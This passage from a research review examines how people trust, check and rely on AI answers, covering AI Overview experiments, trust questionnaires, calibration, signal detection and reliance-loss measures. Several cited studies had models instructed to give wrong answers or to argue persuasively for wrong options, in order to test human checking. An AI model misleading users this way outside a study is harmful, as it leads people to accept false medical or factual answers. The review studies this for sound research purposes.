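A wrong AI overview did similar damage in Bink, Risius and colleagues' *Can You Tell Me?* (2026). Participants searched for the answer to one medical question, such as whether traction helps with lower back pain. One group saw only ordinary search results. Another group also saw an overview written by a model that used search results but had been told to answer the question wrongly. In the group shown the overview, 43.2% of people reached the right answer, compared with 65.9% of those who saw only search results. They were also less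 likely to open at least one result (64.2% compared with 85.2%).

A third group saw the same wrong overview next to a chatbot that coached them in judging sources but didn't give answers. They used the chatbot for about three minutes on average, only 42.4% of them opened a result, and 52.2% answered correctly.

Ordinary search also misled people, and about a third of the first group got the answer wrong. The search results contained twice as many extracts saying a treatment worked as saying it didn't, although two of the three treatments don't work.

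Nobody in this experiment saw a correct overview, so we can't tell from it whether overviews help on balance. The wrong overview lowered the share of correct answers by 22.7 percentage points. If 9% of overviews were wrong and the wrong ones always did this much damage, correct ones would need to raise accuracy by only about 2.2 points to make up for it (0.09 × 22.7 ÷ 0.91). Correct overviews could easily help that much on average while wrong medical answers still did serious harm to the people who got them.

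### AI Overviews in everyday searches

These experiments set people a task, whereas Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, followed people's own Google searches for two weeks. They recruited 1,065 people in the US, who installed a Chrome extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of people in this group and the control group noticed no change or weren't sure.

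Google produced an overview for about 42% of the searches. For those searches, hiding it made a large difference:

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search, excluding adverts | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches that ended without such a click | 72% | 54% |

Overviews therefore reduced these clicks by 38% and made a search 33% more likely to end without one. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen put the figures at 39.8% and 34.5%. The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page. For searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests the extension itself didn't change people's behavior.

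People with overviews reported being no more satisfied than people without them. Both groups gave Google an average of 4.0 to 4.1 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. The survey could have missed a benefit, because it asked about two weeks of searching and most of those searches had no overview. Agarwal and Sen also didn't test whether people found correct answers, so people with overviews may have learned as much from fewer pages, or they may have accepted more errors.

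The fall in clicks doesn't mean that people did 38% less checking either, because without an overview, people usually open a page to find an answer rather than to check one. Clicks on an overview's own sources are a better sign of checking, and *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found them in only 1% of visits to pages with an overview. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the study counted only the first three links in each overview.

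A third group in Agarwal and Sen's experiment had all their searches redirected to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. They clicked on links to other websites even less often, and rated their satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it between 2.9 and 3.2. Many uninstalled the extension that redirected their searches or found a way around it, so the people who disliked AI Mode most had probably left before the survey, which would make the ratings too high. But people may also rate a tool more harshly when they can't choose when to use it, which would make the ratings too low.

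Fewer clicks could eventually make the answers worse. Xu and colleagues report that at least half of the pages AI Overviews cite carry display advertising. The publishers of those pages lose income when readers stay on Google, so they may write fewer pages for AI Overviews to draw on.

### Checking with a document, passages or an explanation

The form of the evidence affects how long people take to check an answer and how many errors they catch. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, asked 162 people to check answers that a model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, covering details such as where a study took place and what it found.

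The model's own answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones and used them 30% of the time. One article reported that giving predators other food had cut attacks on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. The model's wrong version was that it had raised breeding success by 35% and cut predator sightings by 70%.

One group checked the answers against the full article. Another saw the three passages a keyword search ranked most relevant, and the last saw a model's explanation of the answer.

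| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates, given that 30% of the answers were wrong. The times cover only answers that people judged correctly.

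People who read passages took over a quarter less time than those who read the full article, with similar accuracy. People who read explanations were faster still but missed about six in ten errors. Their overall accuracy doesn't show this because most answers were right, and they accepted almost all of those. They also trusted the AI that produced the answers more, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for people who read passages and 4.1 for people who read the full article.

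The explanations were one-sided because Irons and colleagues had asked the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. They had told participants, however, that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. Explanations that gave the evidence for and against each answer might have helped people catch more errors.

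The differences between the groups also depended on the kind of answer. For simple details such as a location, all three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than those with explanations. They also seemed to do better than those with passages, though that gap could be due to chance. Three passages may leave out something that a summary depends on.

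The best kind of help also depends on how common errors are. If people behaved the same way when only 9% of answers were wrong, those given explanations would judge about 93% of answers correctly, compared with 89% for those given the full article and 84% for those given passages. But of every 100 answers, people given explanations would still accept about five wrong ones, while people in the other groups would accept about two. Explanations could therefore suit someone sorting through film recommendations, but would be a poor choice for someone compiling drug doses.

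Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had barely opened the supporting material. Their results therefore measure how well people check when they look at the evidence, but not how many people would look at it.

### When is checking worth the time?

Whether it makes sense to check an answer depends on four things: the chance that the answer is wrong (e), the chance that a check would catch the error (d), the loss if nobody catches it (L) and the cost of the check (c). Checking pays when

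e × d × L > c

Suppose an employee takes a figure from an AI answer for a report. Opening the source takes 2 minutes and catches 60% of errors, and each error that gets through adds an hour of work later. If 9% of answers are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.09 × 0.6 × 60 = 3.24 minutes of later work, which is more than the 2 minutes it takes. If only 1% are wrong, it saves 0.36 minutes and still takes 2. Checking therefore saves time overall only when the error rate is above 2 ÷ (0.6 × 60), or about 5.6%.

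An employee who stops checking when the assistant's error rate falls from 9% to 1% is therefore making a sensible choice, even though some errors will get through. But if an error would waste ten hours instead of one, the break-even error rate drops to about 0.56%, so checking is worthwhile again.

Making checks quicker or more effective also lowers the break-even rate. With the CSIRO times and catch rates and the same one-hour loss, the rate would be about 1.1% for passages and 1.7% for both the full article and the explanation. Checking with the explanation is faster than with the full article, but people miss so many more errors that the break-even rate is no lower. These rates are low partly because participants didn't have to search for the evidence.

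The formula leaves out the time people lose by rejecting right answers. People given passages rejected about 16% of right answers. If 91% of answers are right and replacing a rejected one takes 10 minutes, these rejections add an average of about 1.5 minutes per answer (0.91 × 0.16 × 10), nearly three times as long as the check itself.

Users rarely know the error rate either, and it varies from one question to the next. Suppose 2% of an assistant's answers are wrong, but half the errors are in a tenth of the answers, such as those about recent rule changes. The error rate is then 10% in that tenth and about 1% in the rest. Given the employee's costs, checking is worthwhile for the risky tenth but not for the others. A user who can recognise risky questions can check only that tenth and catch up to half of all the errors, though the checks will miss some.

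People seem to accept fewer wrong AI answers when checking is easier or being right earns them more. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), people solved mazes with a simulated AI that suggested the right exit about 80% of the time. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. On the hardest mazes, they also accepted fewer when the AI's path was highlighted, which made it easy to check, but a written list of turns didn't help. In a group of 15 people who saw the path change colour after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Checking a document takes more judgment than spotting a line through a wall, so these results support the general idea but are weaker evidence of how people will treat citations.

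People who don't check an AI's answer don't necessarily trust it too much. Spatharioti and colleagues paid participants $4 and Bink and colleagues paid theirs £1, with no bonus for being right, so even participants who doubted the AI had little reason to spend another minute checking. In everyday use, the person who decides whether to check may not be the one harmed by a mistake. For example, a doctor saves time by skipping a check, but the patient is harmed if the dose is wrong.

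Participants' confidence in their answers is better evidence that they trusted the AI too much. In the video experiment, average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 even when the assistant misled people. Bink and colleagues' participants were about as confident with the wrong overview (5.27 out of 7) as with ordinary results (5.33). If participants had knowingly taken a risk to save time, they could have reported lower confidence without penalty.

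## How is trust in an answer measured?

Researchers can ask people how much they trust an AI answer, have them choose between two answers, or observe whether they follow an answer. These methods often give different results for the same person, because whether people follow an answer also depends on time, effort and what they already know.

The theory that separates trust from reliance comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. In Lee and See's model, people's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, trust shapes whether they intend to rely on it, and circumstances affect whether they do. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not have enough time to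 switch it on.

### Questionnaires about a system

About 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires, according to an estimate cited in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024). *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) introduced the most popular one, which was developed for automated machinery. Participants rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements are positive, such as "The system is reliable", and five are negative, such as "I am wary of the system". Many researchers reverse the ratings of the negative statements, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12 ratings into a trust score.

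This average treats distrust as the opposite of trust, so someone who rates every statement 6 gets 4.3 and someone who rates every statement 4 gets 4.0. The first person may be both confident in the system and suspicious of it, or may have stopped reading the statements, but the average doesn't show either. When Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, two separate scores fitted the ratings better than one. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two groups of items, but they caution that the split might only reflect the negative wording of the distrust items.

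According to the expert review in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), the questionnaire's developers tested single words but published full statements, without reporting how they turned the words into statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the questionnaire skews ratings upwards. Researchers often reword trust questionnaires, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and rarely test whether the new version still works.

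A trust questionnaire can pick up large differences between systems. McGrath and colleagues had people read about an AI assistant that had once helped them choose a phone plan. In one version the plan suited them, and in the other it had poor reception and too little data. The average trust score was 5.05 for the good assistant and 3.45 for the bad one. A short form with three statements (being confident in the assistant, finding it reliable and being able to trust it) gave averages of 5.22 and 2.66. The short form is quick enough to repeat during an experiment, but it still measures trust in the assistant as a whole, so it can't show which answers a person believes.

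### Questionnaires about an answer

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, measured trust in the answer itself. They showed 4,927 people in the US answers to search queries, such as how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that the answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral combined the five ratings into a trust score.

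An answer can have some of these qualities but not others. For example, the one that left out the museum's January closure was accurate but incomplete. A reader's politics may also affect how biased they rate an answer about gun control.

To show that the five ratings were consistent, Li and Aral reported Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is usually between 0 and 1. It rises when people who give one item a high rating also give the others high ratings. If the ratings of each item vary by about the same amount, alpha depends only on the number of items (k) and their average correlation (r):

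α = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Li and Aral's alphas were all above 0.87, which implies an average correlation between items of at least about 0.57. A 12-item questionnaire with that average correlation would have an alpha of 0.94, because adding items raises alpha even if the average correlation stays the same. McGrath and colleagues found alphas of 0.94 and 0.95 for the 12-item automation questionnaire.

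A high alpha means that a careless rating of one item won't change the total much, but the items may still measure different things. Suppose the seven trust items in the automation questionnaire correlated at 0.8 with one another, as did the five distrust items, but trust items correlated with distrust items at only 0.4. Alpha would still be 0.94.

Alpha also doesn't show that the items measure trust. If readers gave well-written answers higher ratings on all five of Li and Aral's items, alpha would be high even though the score partly measured writing style. Li and Aral also checked that each item had a loading of at least 0.4 on a common factor. At a loading of 0.4, the factor would explain only 16% of the variation in an item (0.4²), and the factor could be a general liking for the answer rather than trust.

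### Confidence that an answer is correct

Researchers can also ask users how likely an answer is to be correct, from 0 to 100. They can compare these estimates directly with the percentage of answers that are correct, which they can't do with a trust rating of 5 out of 7.

People's trust ratings seem to closely track their estimates of an answer's accuracy. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), participants rated 15 AI predictions for trust and trustworthiness and estimated the accuracy of each. The three measures correlated at 0.87 to 0.93. Asking three similar questions together may have raised these correlations, but a separate trust rating seems to add little information once people have estimated an answer's accuracy.

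The wording of the question has to make clear whose answer the person is judging. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions with two options and rate their confidence in their own choice. The participants then discussed some of the questions with an AI adviser and answered again. If someone starts 20% confident in option A and ends 76% confident in option B, which the adviser argued for, the researchers count this as a move from −20 to +76. They halve the difference, giving a shift of 48 points towards the adviser. This shift doesn't measure only trust in the adviser, because a person may follow its argument, check the reasoning and become certain of the answer without trusting the adviser.

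Jones and colleagues use a confidence slider on which 0 means a pure guess. Because a guess between two options is right half the time, 20% on the slider corresponds to a 60% chance of being correct. A researcher who read the 20% as the probability of being correct would wrongly conclude that participants greatly underestimated themselves.

### Choosing between answers and sharing them

Some people rate everything highly, which makes ratings hard to compare. Łajewska and Balog avoided this problem by showing people two answers to the same question and asking "Which response do you trust more?" They measured the share of pairs in which people trusted the better answer more.

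A person's choice between two answers doesn't show how much they trust either one. They may pick the better of two answers they would never act on, or choose the clearer or more practical one, as many participants in this study did. One participant saw no real difference between two answers because they knew nothing about the subject.

Before seeing any explanations of the answers' quality, participants trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons. In the other 216, they either trusted the worse answer more or rated the two equally. The sample was small, with 21 participants, and the six who completed all the tasks made 180 of the 300 comparisons.

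Li and Aral also asked people how willing they would be to share an answer with a friend interested in the topic. Sharing a wrong answer could be embarrassing, so willingness to share an answer suggests some confidence that it is right. But people also share things because they are useful or interesting. Trust and willingness to share were highly correlated for most topics, but not for taxes and inflation. Li and Aral suggest that people trusted those answers more than they wanted to pass them on.

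People's willingness to share information can reflect how interesting they find it as well as how much they trust it. This is less of a problem when comparing groups. Li and Aral showed different groups the same information, labelled as either AI search or ordinary search, so how interesting the information was can't explain why one group was more willing to share it.

### What people do with an answer

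Researchers can also infer trust from behaviour, but every action has other possible explanations:

| What the researcher sees | How trust could explain it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts the answer | They believe it | They already thought so, or have no time to check |
| The user changes their own answer after advice | They trust the adviser more than themselves | They had only been guessing |
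| The user doesn't open the citation | They see no need to check | They know the subject, don't care or didn't notice the link |
| The user spends little time on the answer | They see no need to check | The answer is short, or they have lost interest |
| The user doesn't ask for evidence | They are satisfied | They checked elsewhere |

A change of answer is better evidence of reliance than acceptance alone, because the first answer shows what the person thought before the advice. But some people would change their minds without any advice. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − c) ÷ 2, where c is the person's initial confidence as a fraction. By this estimate, 40% of people who were 20% confident would switch without advice, so if 40% switched after receiving it, the advice would have had no effect.

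Clicks and other checks are harder to interpret. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who had more trust in the AI answers clicked more and spent less time on them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the evidence behind the AI's advice tended to trust the system less. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

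Both results can be true, because people may open a source out of interest as well as doubt. In Li and Aral's experiment, only some participants saw AI answers with reference links, and the links increased both clicks and trust. Combining these participants with the others could also have made trust and clicks appear related even if neither affected the other.

A user's next message can also show whether they accept an answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in two large collections of real chatbot conversations. Of 368,644 replies to an answer that could be checked, 28.7% asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. The other 71.3% counted as accepting the answer, even if the user had checked it in another browser tab. Users who left without replying weren't counted.

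A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels in a sample, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed. Only 1.33% of the answers in the saved records contained a web address, so the figures are weak evidence of how people treat answers with links.

### When stated trust and reliance differ

Suppose a visitor rates their trust in the town's assistant 3 out of 7 because it once got a bus time wrong. It now tells them that the museum closes at 4 pm on Sundays. They think this is 80% likely to be right, but they don't open the link because they had planned to go at noon anyway. The three measurements of their trust differ, though all are accurate: the questionnaire shows low trust, the confidence question shows fairly high trust, and their behaviour looks like complete acceptance.

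Studies of real users find only a loose connection between stated trust and behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on automation and found that the correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low on average. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust questionnaire scores and how often they followed the AI's advice, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following advice.

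Stated trust predicts stated intentions much better. In McGrath and colleagues' studies, agreement with "I can trust the system" correlated at 0.81 to 0.92 with intending to use it, which implies that trust accounted for about two thirds or more of the variation in intention. But people rated both on the same form, and one of the intention items, "I would follow the system's recommendation", is close to a statement of trust. McGrath and colleagues note that they didn't test what people actually did.

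Some questionnaires combine trust in a system's answers and willingness to act on them into one score. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes a minimal trust scale with two questions, one about trusting a machine's outputs and the other about following its advice. If a user trusts the outputs but wouldn't act on them, averaging the two responses hides the difference.

People can also follow an adviser they rate poorly. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, an AI adviser argued for the wrong answer to four questions in a row, and participants learned the correct answer after each one. On a fifth question, 61% still switched to the adviser's answer. When asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7.

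The gap is smaller than it appears from these figures. The researchers picked a fifth question that each participant felt unsure about, and estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Participants also rated the adviser after learning whether its fifth answer was right, so some may have trusted it more when they decided than when they rated it.

People can also trust one adviser more than another without a clear difference in what they decide. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Those who discussed it with GPT-5.5 rated their adviser as much more trustworthy than those who discussed it with another person did, by about 0.9 standard deviations. They planned to donate £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those with a human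 adviser, a difference that could be due to chance.

Trust may still have affected behaviour. Both kinds of adviser suggested about £36 on average when they suggested an amount, so people who followed the AI more closely wouldn't necessarily have donated a different amount. The question also had no correct answer, unlike most questions people ask a search assistant.

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) recommends measuring trust and reliance separately and, where possible, recording whether people accept, reject or verify advice. Recording verification separately is useful because a user who accepts an answer after reading its source has relied on the AI less than one who accepts it immediately.

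### Trust in an answer, a product or AI in general

The gap between trust and reliance arises partly because researchers ask people about a system but observe what they do with individual answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as something people decide case by case. In the museum example, the rating of 3 was about the assistant, while the visitor's decision was about a single answer.

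The broadest surveys ask about AI in general. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that 63% to 70% of people had at least some trust in information from language models about elections, public services, climate change, legal matters and health, compared with 38% for personal relationships. These results show how willing the public is to use such tools, but not whether someone would believe a particular answer about voting.

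Trust in an AI product overlaps only partly with trust in AI in general. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.587 between university students' trust in ChatGPT and their trust in language models overall. Lee and See cite research on trust between people that found no reliable link between trusting people in general and trusting a specific person.

A user's trust in a product also varies with the question. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), one participant said they would never trust ChatGPT with important and complex questions, especially on subjects they knew nothing about. A single rating of this person's trust in ChatGPT would average over all the questions they might ask.

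Some researchers separately measure trust in an AI's predictions, in the confidence scores attached to them, and in its overall capability. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) used a different set of questions for each. A user could then report trusting the AI in general without trusting a confidence score of 95%.

Studies of grounded assistants need to measure trust in each answer, because the same assistant can give a correct, well-supported answer to one question and a wrong answer to the next. A user whose overall trust matches the assistant's average accuracy may still accept all its mistakes. Overall trust is also worth measuring, since it affects whether people use the assistant and how often they check its answers.

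For answers with citations, researchers could ask users separately how likely the answer is to be correct and how likely the source is to support it. A visitor who reads that a museum closes at 5 pm, with a link to an old leaflet, may be sure that the leaflet gives that time but doubt that the time is still right. Long answers need more detailed questions. The AI Overviews on trending searches averaged 13 claims each, and one confidence rating for the whole overview can't show which of those claims a reader believes.

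## How can trust be compared with accuracy?

The simplest way to compare trust with accuracy is to set the share of answers a user accepts against the share that are correct. But the two shares can match even if the user accepts many of the wrong answers.

Suppose three people each judge the same 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct. User A accepts everything. User B accepts 90% at random. User C also accepts 90%, but tends to reject the wrong ones. A decision is right if the user accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one.

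| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 100% | 90% |
| User B | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% |
| User C | 855 of 900 | 45 of 100 | 90% | 91% |

User B's acceptance rate equals the assistant's accuracy, yet B makes fewer right decisions than A, who accepts every answer. C makes the most right decisions, but beats A by only one point because C rejects 45 correct answers along with 55 wrong ones.

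### Calibration error

Calibration is the agreement between how confident people are and how often the answers are correct. To measure it, researchers sort the answers into groups by users' confidence in them. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in the group − share of the group that is correct|

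Suppose 90% of a system's answers are correct. User A, who is 100% confident in every answer, has a calibration error of 0.10, while User B, who is 90% confident in every answer, has an error of zero. User C accepts 900 answers, of which 95% are correct, and rejects 100, of which 45% are correct. If C reports 95% confidence in each accepted answer and 45% in each rejected one, C's calibration error is also zero. Calibration error therefore can't distinguish B from C.

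Researchers can compare trust with accuracy by measuring discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They often use the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, B scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and C scores 0.75. Someone who gave every correct answer 60% and every wrong one 50% would have a perfect AUC of 1 but a calibration error of 0.41.

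A model can also be well calibrated but poor at discrimination, meaning that its confidence doesn't reliably separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies that tested this separation and finds AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% would require withholding more than half of its correct answers. Showing users a model's confidence can therefore give them only limited help in deciding which answers to trust.

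Some studies ask people directly whether their trust fits the system's performance, and User B might well answer yes. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* acknowledges that this question measures perceived calibration.

### What people think a model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The 301 participants saw a question and the model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. They did not see the model's confidence, which was the probability it assigned to its answer. The calibration gap is the difference in calibration error between the two sets of confidence ratings, and the discrimination gap is the difference in AUC. The models answered from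 what they had learned in training, without retrieved documents.

With the models' ordinary explanations, people were barely better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones:

| Model and questions | Model's AUC | People's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were also much worse calibrated than the models. When people judged GPT-3.5, their calibration error was about 0.29, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. On the multiple-choice questions, the error arose mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

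The choice of questions may have caused part of the calibration gap. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions across the range of each model's confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. GPT-3.5 scored 55%, so a participant who gave each of its answers an 80% chance of being right would have a calibration error of about 0.25, even if 80% was a fair estimate for the questions people usually ask. The discrimination gap is stronger evidence, because raising or lowering all of someone's estimates by the same amount doesn't change their AUC.

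In a second experiment, the models gave long explanations, short ones, or a single sentence expressing the model's confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, although those answers were no more accurate. The extra text also didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, as their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence.

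People did trust answers worded "I am not sure" less than those worded "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues used this to simulate a system whose wording matches its confidence, by keeping only the judgments where the two happened to match. Both gaps narrowed. But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions got no more accurate, because they rarely knew enough to correct the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Someone who could look up a doubtful answer would presumably benefit more.

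### Changing an answer after advice

To find out whether advice made a difference, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer first, then see the AI's answer, then decide again. They calculate two rates from the cases where person and AI disagree:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ wrong first answers followed by correct advice

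relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ right first answers followed by wrong advice

A person who first answers 40 questions wrong, gets correct advice on all of them and switches to it on 12 has a relative AI reliance of 30%. If the same person first answers 50 other questions right, gets wrong advice on all of them and keeps their answer on 35, their relative self-reliance is 70%.

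Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI.

| | AI's verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The highlighting seems to have made people more willing to take correct advice, though the result's statistical significance was borderline. The trust questionnaire would not have detected the change.

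*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and ten of them used these rates. Ten others judged only the final decision, and two classified whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. The choice of measure matters when a person and the AI start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it. Studies of final decisions count this as overreliance, while Schemmer and colleagues leave it out because nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect.

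The method fits search assistants less well. People often ask a question because they have no answer of their own, and if they are forced to guess first, they may then defend the guess. Guessing first also doubles the work for each question.

### Signal detection

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general tendency to say yes. For AI answers, H is the share of correct answers the user accepts and F is the share of wrong ones. The measure of discrimination, pronounced "d prime", is

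d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. User B accepts 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, so d′ is 0. User C accepts 95% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones, so d′ is 1.645 − (−0.126), or about 1.77.

The tendency to accept has its own measure, the criterion:

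c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative criterion means that the person accepts answers readily, and a positive one means that they are sceptical. The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how much harm they do. If accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, someone who can't tell correct answers from wrong ones should reject all 1,000 answers in the example, even though 900 are correct.

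A test of trust has to measure how people respond to true statements as well as to errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test which scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. It recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors.

Signal detection puts the hotel reviews in a different light. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% who resisted wrong advice as a sign that people could recognise it. But if people resisted wrong advice 72% of the time, they followed it 28% of the time, and they followed correct advice only 30% of the time. That gives a d′ of about 0.04. Participants mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI said. With highlighted words, d′ rises to about 0.2, which is still low. (These are estimates from group averages.)

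*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found the same stubbornness in a much larger collection of data, which combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and too reluctant to take any. The AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements and people ended up right in about 18, so they would have done better by always taking its advice.

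This is the opposite of the results for wrong AI overviews and misleading video assistants, which people followed too readily. The people in these datasets had formed their own judgment before they saw the AI's, and some were specialists.

A measure can also change which design looks best. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people AI answers to hard science and maths problems that they probably couldn't solve themselves. Half the answers were wrong. The last column follows from the acceptance rates:

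| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The full reasoning did just as well on d′, which measures that ability separately from people's overall readiness to accept answers, but it also made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. Each group made only about 200 judgments, so the margin of error on each d′ is around 0.4 and the ranking could easily change.

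The share of right decisions can mislead in another way when it is the only measure. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised this share by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%). They had just followed the AI more, which leads to more right decisions when most of its advice is right.

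### Two sources of loss

User A and User B both need help, but not the same help. A should accept fewer answers, while B already accepts the right number and needs to choose them better. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure the two problems separately by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The calculation uses four scores:

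1. The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following one's own first answer, whichever is higher.
2. The benchmark is the score of the ideal decision-maker, who picks the better answer in each case.
3. The constrained benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would score if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did.
4. The last is the person's actual score.

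reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

To apply this to the three users, suppose every question has two possible answers, the users initially picked the one the AI didn't, and each correct final answer earns a point. Always following the AI earns 900 points, which is the baseline. If the sources reveal every error the AI makes, the ideal decision-maker earns 1,000, which is the benchmark, so the difference is 100.

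User A follows the AI every time. An ideal decision-maker who had to do the same would earn only 900 points, so A's reliance loss is (1,000 − 900) ÷ 100, or 1. Users B and C have no reliance loss because each follows the AI 900 times, which is how often it is right. B earns 820 points, a discrimination loss of 1.8, and C earns 910, a loss of 0.9.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate minus accuracy | 10 points | 0 | 0 |
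| d′ | Can't be calculated | 0 | 1.77 |
| Switched to correct advice | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 0% | 10% | 55% |
| Reliance loss | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
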